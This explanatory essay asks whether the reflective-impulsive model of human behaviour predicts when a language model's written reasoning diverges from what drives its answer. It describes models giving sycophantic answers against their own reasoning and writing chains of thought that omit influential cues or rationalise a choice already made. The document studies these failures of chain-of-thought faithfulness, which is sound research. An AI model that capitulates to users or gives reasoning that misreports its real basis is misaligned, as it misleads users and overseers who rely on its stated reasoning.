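# Does the reflective-impulsive model of human behaviour predict when a language model's stated reasoning parts from what drives its output?

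## Stated reasoning, heuristics and conflicting pressures in people and language models

The reflective-impulsive model is a social psychology theory of what produces human behaviour, including behaviour that goes against a person's own decisions. Fritz Strack and Roland Deutsch published it in 2004 in *Reflective and Impulsive Determinants of Social Behavior*. They propose that deliberate decisions and impulses compete to control what a person does, and that conditions such as distraction or hunger make the impulse more likely to win. A related problem seems to arise in language models. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer sometimes departs from that reasoning or depends on something it never mentions. No published study appears to apply Strack and Deutsch's theory by name to language models, so any case for or against the comparison has to rest mostly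 on indirect evidence.

Strack and Deutsch give the example of a dieter who faces a second dessert. Seeing it triggers a learned readiness to eat, but the dieter wants to lose weight and has decided to leave it and go for a walk. If the dieter eats it anyway, the sincere and sensible reasons they could have given for abstaining a minute earlier would have been a poor guide to what they did. Greek philosophers called acting against one's own values akrasia. Hofmann, Friese and Strack (2009), in *Impulse and Self-Control From a Dual-Systems Perspective*, describe people in this position as torn between long-term goals and impulses that promise immediate pleasure.

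Suppose a user tells a language model that Istanbul is surely the capital of Turkey, then asks it to name the capital. The model answers Istanbul, though it would have answered Ankara without the remark. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, call this factual sycophancy, in which a model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject as false because the user appears to support it. If the model wrote out some reasoning first, that reasoning may have led to Ankara, or it may have supported Istanbul without mentioning the user's remark.

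The parallel is looser than it looks, because seeing a dessert tells the dieter nothing new about what suits a diet, while a user's statement about the capital of Turkey is at least weak information, and a sensible answerer would give it some weight. Shapira and colleagues start from this difference. They treat sycophancy as an excess of something useful, which is revising answers in light of what a prompt contains. On their account, a changed answer is not necessarily a fault. They judge a revision by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves true.

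### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network takes in the user's prompt and the model's output so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, write the probability of token v as P(v | t<sub>&lt;i</sub>, x), where x is the input and t<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the tokens before position i. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

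The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a check. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but an answer can still change with the text the network is processing and with some randomness in how tokens are picked.

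A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a chain of thought, or intermediate steps, before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then defends the answer line by line, including by claiming that a white cube appears dark in coffee. The reasoning model first works through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Both responses give reasons, but those in the wrong response come after the answer and could not have contributed to it.

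A chain of thought can help because each written step becomes part of the input for every later token, so the final answer can draw on it. But the answer can also draw directly on the prompt, which is still in the input. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, and nothing in the procedure forces the two to agree.

Some models let the user switch reasoning off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how this works in a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The developers trained a single model on some examples with a chain of thought and others with the space for it left empty. When a response starts with an empty reasoning block, the model goes directly to its answer. Users can also limit the length of the reasoning. When it reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a statement that time is short and the solution must come now. The model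 then answers from whatever it has written. The developers did not separately train the model to answer from unfinished reasoning; this ability emerged once the model could work both with and without reasoning.

With these controls, a researcher can put the same question to the same weights and compare the answers given with and without reasoning. The Qwen3 developers drew their no-reasoning training examples from a separately curated set that included creative writing, role-play and a good deal of translation. The no-reasoning answer is therefore what the model learned to produce in that mode. It may differ from the answer the model was leaning towards at the start of a run with reasoning, so it is not necessarily the model's impulse.

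Outsiders can control and observe less of the reasoning in the strongest commercial models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, lists several on which users cannot switch reasoning off, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Users can lower an "effort" setting, which makes the model reason less often and less deeply. They never see the raw chain of thought, only a summary written by a different model or an empty field. Researchers who use the public interface can therefore compare the answer with, at most, a summary of the reasoning.

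### Heuristics, cues and conflicting pressures

A heuristic in a language model is a learned shortcut that favours an answer because of a surface feature, such as a default, a majority view or a familiar pairing of words. For example, a question that spread across social media in February 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, which is commonly associated with short distances, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

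Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measure the strength of such a shortcut by computing log p(walk) − log p(drive) from the probabilities a model assigns to the two answers. A score of zero means the answers are equally likely. A score of 2.2, the weakest average lean among the six models that preferred walking in their main test, corresponds to odds of about nine to one in favour of walking. They then change the distance and recompute the score to measure how much the answer depends on it, which requires no claim about a model's desires or awareness. They also point out that a correct answer proves little, because a model that prefers driving whatever the errand gets the car-wash question right. Its error shows only when the errand changes to buying a gift card there.

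A cue is something in the prompt that pushes the model towards one answer, such as the 50 metres or the remark about Istanbul. Cues are far easier to experiment with than heuristics, because a researcher can add a cue to the prompt or remove it, whereas a heuristic is in the model's weights. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses six types of cue, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and information in a question's metadata.

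Pressures conflict when two influences favour different outputs, as when the facts point to Ankara but the user says Istanbul. If the user had said Ankara, the answer would have been Ankara whichever influence produced it, so it would be little evidence of which one was in control. Strack and Deutsch make the same distinction for people. A decision and an impulse may activate the same behaviour, which then comes more easily, or they may activate incompatible ones, and the person may feel tempted.

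### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is the extent to which stated reasoning reports what produced the output. It applies to the reasons a person gives as well as to a model's chain of thought. It is separate from correctness, since a correct answer can come with a false account of how it was produced.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought, which a school problem from the paper helps to explain. A right triangle has legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The chain of thought works out that the third side is 13, adds the three lengths and gives a perimeter of 30. Causal relevance requires each step to affect the answer. If someone could replace a step with its negation and the answer stayed at 30, that step would fail the condition. Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning. Suppose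 the prompt contains a false hint that the three lengths add up to 32, and the model copies 32 into its last line. The steps about the third side are still correct, but they no longer account for the answer. Completeness requires the chain to disclose every critical factor, which here includes the hint. Soundness requires the steps to meet the standards of good reasoning.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions, because a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning faithfully by writing down exactly the bad steps it relied on. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Only the causal conditions and completeness matter for the question of what drives an output. They are less demanding than they may sound, because Barez and colleagues require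 a chain of thought only to identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, not to list every internal computation.

### Three gaps between reasoning and output

Reasoning can fail these conditions in quite different ways, and a finding about one kind of failure may not apply to another.

In an *override*, the stated reasoning reaches one conclusion and the output follows another. For example, a model might work through a question about a tax deadline, write that the date is 31 January, and then answer 31 March to a user who has been insisting on March. A reader can find this gap by comparing the reasoning with the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) make this comparison in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. They classify the reasoning and the answer separately as right or wrong, and call correct reasoning with an incorrect answer "unfaithful capitulation".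 The comparison can be difficult in practice because a long chain of reasoning may include several dates, and someone has to determine which one is its conclusion. It also doesn't show why the answer differs from the reasoning. To attribute the difference to the user's insistence, a researcher must run the conversation again without it.

Override is almost exactly the dieter's case, because the behaviour contradicts a recorded decision. If the reflective-impulsive model applies to language models at all, it should apply to override. Strack and Deutsch describe boundary conditions, such as mental load, that shift control between decision and impulse. A counterpart to these conditions in language models would predict when overrides become more common.

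With an *unstated influence*, the reasoning and output agree, but the reasoning omits a factor that changed both. For example, a model compares two job applicants, and the prompt mentions in passing that the manager likes the second. The chain of thought focuses on the second applicant's experience, and the model recommends her. Without the remark, the chain of thought focuses on the first applicant's qualifications, and the model recommends him. Neither text looks suspicious when read alone, so detecting the influence requires running the prompt with and without the cue, often enough to rule out chance, and then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young therefore includes only cases in which the cue changed the answer, and reports how often the chain of thought acknowledged it.

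Strack and Deutsch allow for something like this in people. Some considerations come to mind more readily than others for reasons unrelated to their merit, and they can steer a person's deliberation without the person noticing. The person then acts exactly as decided. The boundary conditions concern whether an impulse or a decision prevails when the two conflict. Since no impulse has overridden a decision here, they do little to predict when an unstated influence should occur.

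An *after-the-fact reason* is one produced to fit a choice that was already made. Suppose a model has to pick one of two names for a bakery. Its internal state already determines the shorter name before it writes any reasoning, and it then writes a paragraph that weighs both names and favours the shorter. Every sentence in that paragraph may be true, even though the paragraph had no effect on the choice. To show this, researchers need evidence from before the reasoning begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) look for what they call the pre-committed answer in the network's internal activity at the last token before the reasoning. They find a pattern there that predicts the answer, use it to push the activity towards the opposite answer at every token the model then writes, and check whether the final answer flips.

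An easier test removes or corrupts the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes, but it can conflate two questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates whether a model needs the chain to reach its answer from whether a wrong chain constrains what follows. A model might reach the answer without a chain and still follow a mistaken one that an experimenter supplies. If the model gives its usual answer without a chain, that is also weak evidence that the chain normally has no effect, because different processes can produce the same result.

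The reflective-impulsive model is least useful for explaining this gap between stated reasoning and what drives output. Strack and Deutsch allow that people infer their own attitudes from what they have done, but their theory explains what produces behaviour and mostly doesn't cover justifications made to fit a choice already settled.

The gaps can overlap. If the manager's remark fixes the recommendation before any reasoning starts and the chain never mentions it, the chain gives an after-the-fact reason and also leaves an influence unstated. A study that reports only a rate of "unfaithful" reasoning may be counting any mixture of these gaps, so its relevance to the reflective-impulsive model depends on which of them its method could detect.

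### Three views of the relation

The reflective-impulsive model is one of the dual-process theories, which hold that human thinking draws on fast, autonomous processing and on slower processing that depends on working memory. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) object to critics who treat these as a single theory, because in some versions the fast process supplies a default that slower thought may or may not correct, while in others the two run side by side and any conflict between them must be resolved. Strack and Deutsch's model is of the second kind. It covers behaviour as well as judgement, since they wanted to explain akrasia (acting against one's better judgement), which they found earlier dual-process models had not addressed.

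Researchers disagree about whether language models have the division between impulse and deliberation that the reflective-impulsive model describes in people. Some think they do, with learned heuristics in place of impulse and the chain of thought in place of deliberation. Ziabari and colleagues borrow the vocabulary of fast and slow thinking in this spirit. Others think a model's answer is generally fixed before it writes its reasons. A third view is that whether the stated reasoning governs the answer depends on what the task demands and how developers trained the model.

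## How the reflective-impulsive model explains acting against one's own decision

Akrasia is a problem for any theory on which people do what they believe is good for them. Strack and Deutsch start from three older explanations. Socrates blamed ignorance, and some modern economists trace irrational choices to missing information. Habit theories hold that people repeat what they have often done before, without much thought about whether it is useful. Drive theories hold that needs such as hunger and thirst can be strong enough to determine behaviour at once. Ignorance doesn't explain why a dieter eats a second dessert while knowing what it will do. Habit or hunger could explain the eating, but neither accounts for the decision the dieter acted against.

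Strack and Deutsch treat a decision as one of several influences on behaviour, and the others can override it. They set out the model in ten theses and say that few of the components are new. The idea of competing action schemas, for instance, comes from the psychologists Norman and Shallice.

### Two systems running at once

In this model, a reflective system and an impulsive system jointly produce social behaviour. The impulsive system is always active and processes everything a person perceives, while the reflective system runs alongside it only some of the time. Thinking about a dessert therefore doesn't switch off the learned response to seeing it.

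The reflective system needs a lot of mental capacity. Krishna and Strack (2017), in *Reflection and Impulse as Determinants of Human Behavior*, place its operations in working memory, which can hold only a limited number of statements at a time, and distraction takes up some of that space. Strack and Deutsch also expect reflection to work best at moderate arousal and worse in panic or drowsiness. The impulsive system needs little capacity, so it can control behaviour in conditions that disable reflection. Most of the model's predictions about which system prevails in a conflict come from this difference in capacity.

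The systems also represent things differently. The impulsive system is a network of associative links, which form when things occur close together or resemble each other. When one element becomes active, activation spreads to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of each link. A link only passes on activation, so the sight of grey hair may activate "elderly", and "elderly" may activate "slow", even in someone who doesn't believe that old people are slow. Links change gradually over many experiences.

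The reflective system forms propositions by joining elements from the impulsive system with a relation such as "is a" or "causes" and assigning the result a truth value. Krishna and Strack give the example of someone choosing lunch who holds that salad is healthy, that muffins are not, and that being healthy is good. This person can conclude that salad is good without ever having enjoyed one. A single new fact can reverse that conclusion, whereas an associative link would need many repetitions to change.

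The reflective and impulsive systems influence each other. Reflection draws its material from the impulsive system, which serves as long-term memory, and every proposition a person considers activates its elements there. Both kinds of representation ultimately run on networks of neurons. Strack and Deutsch distinguish them by what those networks compute, and do not claim that the brain has a separate organ for each system.

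### How a conflict is resolved

A person reaches a decision by weighing how good an action's possible consequences are and how likely the action is to bring them about. Krishna and Strack describe a common formal version, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its perceived likelihood and adds up the products. An impulse involves no such estimate. Seeing a cup activates the impulse to drink because cups and drinking have gone together before.

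The model's most important structural claim is that the reflective and impulsive systems both produce behaviour by activating behavioural schemas. A behavioural schema is a learned bundle that joins a situation, an action and its usual consequences, and it belongs to the impulsive system. Activating one part activates the rest. When a schema's activation passes a threshold, the person carries out the action. A decision therefore leads to action only by activating a schema, and other schemas may compete with that one.

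In the dieter's case, the sight of the dessert activates a schema for eating, and the decision activates one for walking. The two actions are incompatible, so the schemas inhibit each other. Hofmann and colleagues describe the outcome as winner-takes-all, meaning that the more strongly activated schema determines the action and the other has no effect on it.

Strack and Deutsch describe this contest without equations, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the dieter thinks eating is certain to bring a pleasure worth 3 and has a 50% chance of causing a setback worth −10. Eating scores 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2. A walk has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 2, so it scores 1.8, and the dieter decides to walk.

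Suppose the sight of the dessert sends 0.7 units of activation to the eating schema. The walking schema receives 0.1 units from habit and up to 0.8 from the decision, depending on how much capacity is free. Each schema loses half of what the other receives, and an action needs at least 0.4 units to go ahead. With full capacity, walking ends at 0.9 − 0.35 = 0.55 and eating at 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25, so the dieter walks. If a phone call takes up half the dieter's capacity, the decision contributes only 0.4. Walking then ends at 0.15 and eating at 0.45, so the dieter eats.

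| Invented example | Full capacity | Distracted | Full capacity, very hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sent to eating | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Activation sent to walking | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Eating after inhibition | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Walking after inhibition | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Action | Walks | Eats | Eats |

The phone call reduces the dieter's capacity without making the dessert more attractive. Hunger strengthens the impulse while capacity stays the same. The dieter has made the same decision for the same reasons in all three columns, so even an honest statement of those reasons would predict the behaviour in only one.

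This arithmetic assumes that distraction leaves the decision intact and only weakens its effect. Hofmann and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which a shortage of capacity makes it harder for people to keep a standard such as "no second desserts" in mind and to check their behaviour against it. A distracted dieter may then eat the dessert because they no longer have the standard in mind. If asked for reasons at that moment, the dieter might give none against the dessert, despite having stated several ten minutes earlier. Whether people's stated reasoning contradicts their behaviour can therefore depend on when they give it.

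The explanation also risks being circular, because whenever the dieter eats, one can say that the eating schema must have been stronger. The theory does not fix the strengths or the threshold, so a single lapse can't count against it. Researchers can test it by comparing the same conflict under different conditions, or by measuring the impulse separately beforehand, as Hofmann and colleagues recommend. They have attempted such tests with mental load, alcohol and earlier acts of self-control.

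People can also use indirect means to make the reflective system more likely to control their behaviour. Strack and Deutsch think the most effective is to look away from the dessert, since this removes the source of the impulse's activation. Krishna and Strack give the example of Odysseus, who expected to find the Sirens' song irresistible and had himself tied to the mast. This worked because he changed his situation before any impulse competed with his decision.

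### Delayed decisions, orientations and needs

People often decide to do something later, as when someone decides at lunch to post a letter on the way home. Keeping the posting schema active all afternoon would use up capacity, and the person might act on it too early. Strack and Deutsch therefore add a process they call intending, which monitors for the right conditions, reactivates the decision when they arise, and ends once the person has reached the goal. If the letter stays in the bag, the decision may not have come back to mind at the postbox, so the failure need not mean that an impulse won.

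Only the reflective system can represent the future as such. Strack and Deutsch support this with their own, then unpublished, experiment, in which participants opened red and blue doors on a screen. Doors of one colour revealed a very unpleasant photograph for 0.8 seconds and, four seconds later, a very pleasant one for four seconds. Doors of the other colour revealed the pleasant photograph first, for the shorter time, and the unpleasant one later, for the longer time. When asked, people more often chose the doors with the delayed but longer pleasure. A separate task measured how easily they could stop themselves from opening a door once they had begun to respond. Stopping was harder when the immediate photograph was pleasant.

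The preference and the impulse therefore favoured different doors. If the result holds, it is good evidence for two influences with different time horizons, but the experiment didn't show anyone choosing against their own decision. Difficulty in stopping measures how strong an impulse is, and a person may still resist a strong impulse.

The impulsive system's links change slowly, but two further mechanisms let it respond to circumstances. The first is a general orientation towards either approach or avoidance. Good news, a pleasant feeling or pulling something closer can each produce an approach orientation, which makes it easier to process positive information and perform other approach behaviours. Avoidance works the same way with negative information. In a study by Chen and Bargh that Strack and Deutsch cite, participants classified positive words faster by pulling a lever and negative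 words faster by pushing it. Some of this literature has since proved difficult to replicate.

Because thoughts and actions influence each other, an action can affect what comes to mind even when the person does not recognise the action's meaning. Participants who nodded while listening to words, supposedly to test headphones, later recognised the positive words better, while those who shook their heads recognised the negative words better.

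The other mechanism is deprivation. When a person lacks food, schemas for actions that have relieved hunger in the past become more active, and related things become easier to notice. Strack and Deutsch cite a 1953 experiment in which people who had not eaten for 10 or 24 hours recognised briefly shown food words faster than neutral ones. People who had just had a snack did not. The mechanism applies only to needs a person can feel. High blood pressure also disturbs the body's balance, but nobody feels it as a craving, so no schema becomes attached to it.

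### Why "don't" can backfire

Negating a proposition reverses its truth value, but an associative link has no truth value to reverse. The model therefore predicts that when someone hears "no money" without the time, intention or capacity to work out what it means, the immediate effect will resemble that of hearing "money". The concepts "no" and "money" both become active, but the person does not apply one to the other.

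Strack and Deutsch cite a study in which Gilbert, Krull and Malone taught people an invented vocabulary with statements such as "a waihas is a fish". Participants learned straight afterwards whether each statement was true or false, sometimes while distracted. When they had been distracted, they later remembered false statements as true more often than true ones as false. Because that could be a failure of memory, Deutsch, Gawronski and Strack used priming, in which a phrase appears just before a word and changes how fast people classify it. Negated and affirmed phrases had the same effect on speed, although people's deliberate ratings took account of the negation.

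Mental load can produce a similar failure in movement. In *The Putt and the Pendulum*, Wegner, Ansfield and Pilloff (1998) asked people to hold a pendulum, a weight on a string, and either keep it steady or keep it from swinging along one particular line. Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, shows sample traces of both tasks, with and without the distraction of counting backwards from 1000 by threes. Under distraction, the pendulum swung more along the line when people were trying to prevent that movement than when they had no such instruction.

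Strack and Deutsch propose that the instruction activates a schema for swinging along the line, and that people busy with counting lack the capacity to negate it. Wegner instead proposes that mental control involves a conscious effort to reach the desired state and an unconscious monitor that searches for signs of failure. Mental load weakens the effort but not the monitor, whose search makes the unwanted outcome more likely.

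Both explanations predict the main pendulum result, so it doesn't favour either one. *The Putt and the Pendulum* also reports that such errors were more evident when participants could see what they were doing, which fits the idea of a monitor that looks for mistakes. Strack and Deutsch could reply that the sight of the swinging weight is also input to the unwanted schema. Wegner cites a finding from another task that is harder for them to explain. People who concentrated on certain words under load became slower to name the ink colour of *other* words, apparently because those words came to mind more easily. They had been told what to think about, not what to avoid. If the same mechanism produces both results, a failure to process "not" can't be the whole explanation of the pendulum.

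Later evidence on negation is mixed. *There was not, they did not* reviews priming studies in which negated words act much like affirmed ones, and other work in which requests to ignore an object drew attention to it. But *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* describes experiments in which negation seemed to make a concept less available. Participants read a sentence and then responded to a word or picture from it, and they were slower and less accurate when the sentence had negated the concept.

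The findings may be compatible, since someone who has understood a whole sentence has had a chance to apply the negation, while someone reacting to a briefly shown phrase may not have. Researchers agree more that negation takes effort. *Benefiting from binary negations?* found that people had less visual processing capacity after a negated instruction than after a positive one, and *Can We Prepare to Negate?* calls negation typically effortful while noting that researchers still dispute which conditions help or hinder it. Krishna and Strack concede that the priming result is not universal, but the handbook chapter *Changing Behavior Using the Reflective-Impulsive Model* (2020) still lists an inability to process negations as a limit of the impulsive system. It is safer to claim that negating something usually takes mental capacity, so mental load should make "don't" less effective.

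### What practice changes

Practice makes many tasks automatic. Strack and Deutsch argue that it does so by replacing the reasoning with something else. They reject the view that the same reasoning just becomes faster and drops out of awareness, quoting other psychologists who call it "theoretically parsimonious, intuitively compelling, and wrong".

A child who works out 7 × 8 by repeated addition has the question and the answer in mind together. After enough repetitions the two become associated, and the question alone brings 56 to mind. The impulsive system can now supply this answer, but it cannot add, so the child still has to work out 17 × 8. Strack and Deutsch make the point with negation. Most English speakers understand "no way" immediately because the phrase has acquired a meaning of its own, but they still have to apply the "no" to understand "no hay", however many times they have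 said "no way".

Practice also makes procedures come to mind more readily, and can link them to the situations where they are useful or to other procedures that usually follow. Krishna and Strack add that planning may become pleasant for someone whose plans tend to succeed. But they insist that reasoning with propositions never becomes automatic, so even a thoughtful person who runs out of capacity can't rely on habit to do it.

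Practice can strengthen the association it was meant to remove. Krishna and Strack describe training programmes that aimed to reduce automatic stereotyping. Stereotyping weakened when participants practised affirming pairings that went against the stereotype, but it increased when they only practised rejecting pairings that fitted it, because each rejection paired the group with the stereotyped trait again.

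The model also implies, though Strack and Deutsch do not spell this out, that the reasons people give for a practised response may not describe how they produced it. An adult who immediately answers 56 when asked for seven times eight can still explain the answer by adding up eights. The explanation is valid, and it may describe how the person first learned the answer, but the person did not add up eights this time.

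### How the model allows each gap

Because schemas compete to control behaviour, an impulse can override a decision. Krishna and Strack describe an extreme case in which someone has decided against a dessert, but their eyes and hands seem to move towards it on their own. Cognitive load, arousal and deprivation should all make such cases more common.

Strack and Deutsch hold that the reflective system makes *all* judgements and decisions, including lazy ones, so acting against one's own decision is not a contest between a quick judgement and a slow one. Someone who trusts a long message because "length implies strength" has applied a simple rule to a proposition, and the impulsive system has at most supplied the material. A wrong answer reached through a shortcut is therefore not necessarily an impulsive act in their sense, which complicates any comparison with systems whose only behaviour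 is to give answers.

Reflection depends on what comes to mind, so an influence on a person's judgement can go unstated. Krishna and Strack note that someone deciding what would be healthy at a cafeteria counter is unlikely to think of tennis, though it is healthy too. The surroundings have narrowed the options before the person starts reasoning about them. Anchoring is a better-studied case. If people first judge whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres, their estimates of its length move towards that figure. Mussweiler and Strack attribute this to the comparison, which selectively brings to mind facts that fit the figure. A person could honestly give those facts as reasons for the estimate without mentioning the 5,000 kilometres.

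Feelings can enter deliberation in a similar way. In a card game that Strack and Deutsch cite, two decks offered high gains with occasional heavy losses, while two others paid less per card but more overall. Players said they had a feeling about which decks were good long before they could describe the payoffs, and their skin conductance changed before they picked a risky card. They often chose based on that feeling. It came from the impulsive system and was fairly good evidence for a decision they could not yet fully justify, so influence from outside a person's stated reasoning is not always a source of error.

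In the model, people can form after-the-fact reasons by drawing inferences from their own behaviour. Someone who notices that they have finished the dessert may conclude that they must have wanted it more than they thought. This inference is reflective and requires the person to classify what they did. Strack and Deutsch also describe a version that occurs before any action. A person who feels drawn towards someone may treat that pull as information about the other person, and judge them favourably because of it. The stated reason then comes after the inclination it supports, although it may still affect what the person does next. The theory gives little guidance on when people will make such inferences or when the reasons will be false.

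### What a verbal report measures

If two systems compete for control of behaviour, researchers need to know which one a person's own account reflects. Hofmann and colleagues argue that questionnaires and other verbal self-reports are suitable measures of the reflective system, because its propositions form the basis of conscious experiences that people can communicate. For the impulsive system, they recommend indirect tests, such as measuring how fast someone sorts pictures of chocolate together with pleasant or unpleasant words.

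A verbal report is therefore evidence about a person's standard, but not about the impulse that competes with it. When a dieter says "I try to stop eating before I am full", the statement can accurately describe the standard and still predict little about behaviour on an evening when the impulse is stronger. Asking more carefully would not improve the prediction, because the missing information concerns the impulse and the conditions under which it conflicts with the standard.

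The claim is narrow, and it is deduced from the model rather than discovered independently. Hofmann and colleagues use self-reports to measure people's standards and evaluations, usually before the behaviour in question. They do not show that people can correctly explain afterwards why they acted as they did. Awareness also does not divide neatly between the two systems, and Strack and Deutsch decline to define them by consciousness. The impulsive system can produce a feeling whose source the person does not know, and Krishna and Strack allow that some reflective operations need so little capacity that they occur without awareness. A person may therefore be able to report part of an impulse, such as a craving, but be unable to report part of the reasoning behind a decision.

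## The view that the split carries over to language models

Strack and Deutsch define the reflective and impulsive systems by how each represents and processes information, so the definition is not restricted to people. If language models have a version of both, with heuristics as impulses and the chain of thought as deliberation, a heuristic overrides the chain of thought's conclusion when it is strong enough.

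The case for this view begins with how the impulsive system's links record which things occur together without representing why. Pre-training does something similar, because much of what predicts a word is which other words usually appear with it. Text about short distances often mentions walking, so such training should make a model lean towards walking to the car wash. But the comparison is incomplete, because a network of simple links could not translate a sentence that was new to it, whereas a language model can, even without writing any reasoning.

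A chain of thought resembles reflection in several ways. The model writes it one step at a time, in sentences that can be true or false and that are connected by words such as "because" and "so". A single fact can reverse the conclusion, such as the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. Each sentence the model writes also changes the probability of later words, just as a person's propositions activate associations.

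Both influences also reach the output by the same route. Strack and Deutsch call behavioural schemas the "final common pathway" to behaviour, and the counterpart in a language model is the set of probabilities for the next token. When the model answers, the association with short distances raises the probability of "walk" and the written conclusion raises that of "drive". Software that samples from these probabilities will sometimes pick the less likely option. The model also has to produce some token, with no threshold to pass first, whereas a person torn between two actions can do neither.

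### Who draws the analogy, and how far they commit to it

Researchers mostly take the analogy from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose System 1 is fast and automatic and whose System 2 is slow and effortful. Stanford's business school describes an early example from the psychologist Michal Kosinski and his colleagues. ChatGPT-4 got nearly 80% of their test problems right when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers stopped it from doing so, it still outperformed people, which Kosinski took as evidence that models' "intuitions" may be better than ours. But a model can answer correctly without visible reasoning for many reasons, including training on similar problems.

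Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, make a more limited claim. They had six models shop in a simulated online grocery, with reasoning either off or set high, and treated the two settings as stand-ins for Systems 1 and 2. To check this, they asked the same models to count letters, which Kahneman gives as an example of a System 2 task. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it, and most of the gain came from made-up words, whose letter counts the models could not have memorised.

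Halimeh and colleagues call the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic" and do not claim that the models have either system. The check only partly supports even this modest position. It used five items and showed that reasoning helps with counting, but it did not show whether an answer given without reasoning has anything in common with an impulse.

Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, commit themselves to more. They prompted 15 models to answer either immediately or after reasoning. They attribute the accuracy of the immediate answers to retrieved knowledge, and the difference between the two accuracies to reasoning:

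δ = A<sub>slow</sub> − A<sub>fast</sub> = δ<sub>c</sub> − δ<sub>o</sub>

Here δ<sub>c</sub> is the share of questions on which reasoning changed a wrong answer to a right one, and δ<sub>o</sub> is the share on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one. On a broad test of academic knowledge, reasoning changed 13.8% of the smallest Qwen model's answers from wrong to right and 17.7% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Across all 15 models, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 19 points in mathematics and lowered it by 3 in political science.

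Yang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity under the two prompts. They conclude that knowledge retrieval occurs mainly in the lower layers, which process the input first, and reasoning in the higher ones. The comparison shows where processing differs between the prompts, but every token passes through all the layers under both, so the result only comes close to giving each system its own location. Yang and colleagues also assume that a model forms the quick answer first and then adjusts it. Strack and Deutsch describe systems that run side by side and compete, so even clear evidence for Yang and colleagues' scheme would favour a different dual-process theory.

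Ziabari and colleagues treat the split as a spectrum. They used GPT-4o to generate 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer, from examples that cognitive scientists had written. The scientists checked the results and revised about a fifth of the answers. Ziabari and colleagues then trained models to prefer one style or the other. The deliberate models did better at arithmetic, and the intuitive ones did better on most tests of common sense. When they trained seven more models on mixtures of the two styles, accuracy changed steadily with the mixture. They had edited both kinds of answer to about the same length, so the result is more about the style of written answers than about whether the model reasons.

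Others use the same terms in ways that conflict with these accounts. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token. He reserves System 1 for models that return a decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one or a few passes through the network. By this definition, even an answer that a language model gives without reasoning first belongs to System 2. The labels are evidently used too loosely to settle much, so the theory has to be compared with language models part by part.

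### Which parts of the theory have a counterpart

Capacity has the most straightforward counterpart in a language model. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain of thought allows more steps before the answer. Cutting the chain short limits a model's reasoning somewhat as a phone call limits the dieter's. The limits differ in kind, though, because a person's working memory holds a few statements and loses those they don't rehearse, whereas everything a model has written normally stays in its input.

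More capacity for reasoning doesn't always help, either. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested models on stories that ask what one character believes about another's beliefs. OpenAI's o3 answered 83.8% correctly at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% without reasoning and 48.1% with it, but 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which may explain some of the lower scores with more reasoning. The errors of another model, DeepSeek-R1, cluster at about the length where that cap would cut a response off.

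Negation has a plausible counterpart in language models, but the evidence is mixed. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine openly available models not to mention a certain word, then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the instruction made the forbidden word more probable, especially when the added text was on a related topic. The largest recent model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no such effect. The comparison prompts omitted the whole instruction, including the forbidden word, so the effect could come from simply mentioning the word. Testing Strack and Deutsch's claim that "no money" initially works like "money" would require a comparison with a prompt that mentions the word approvingly.

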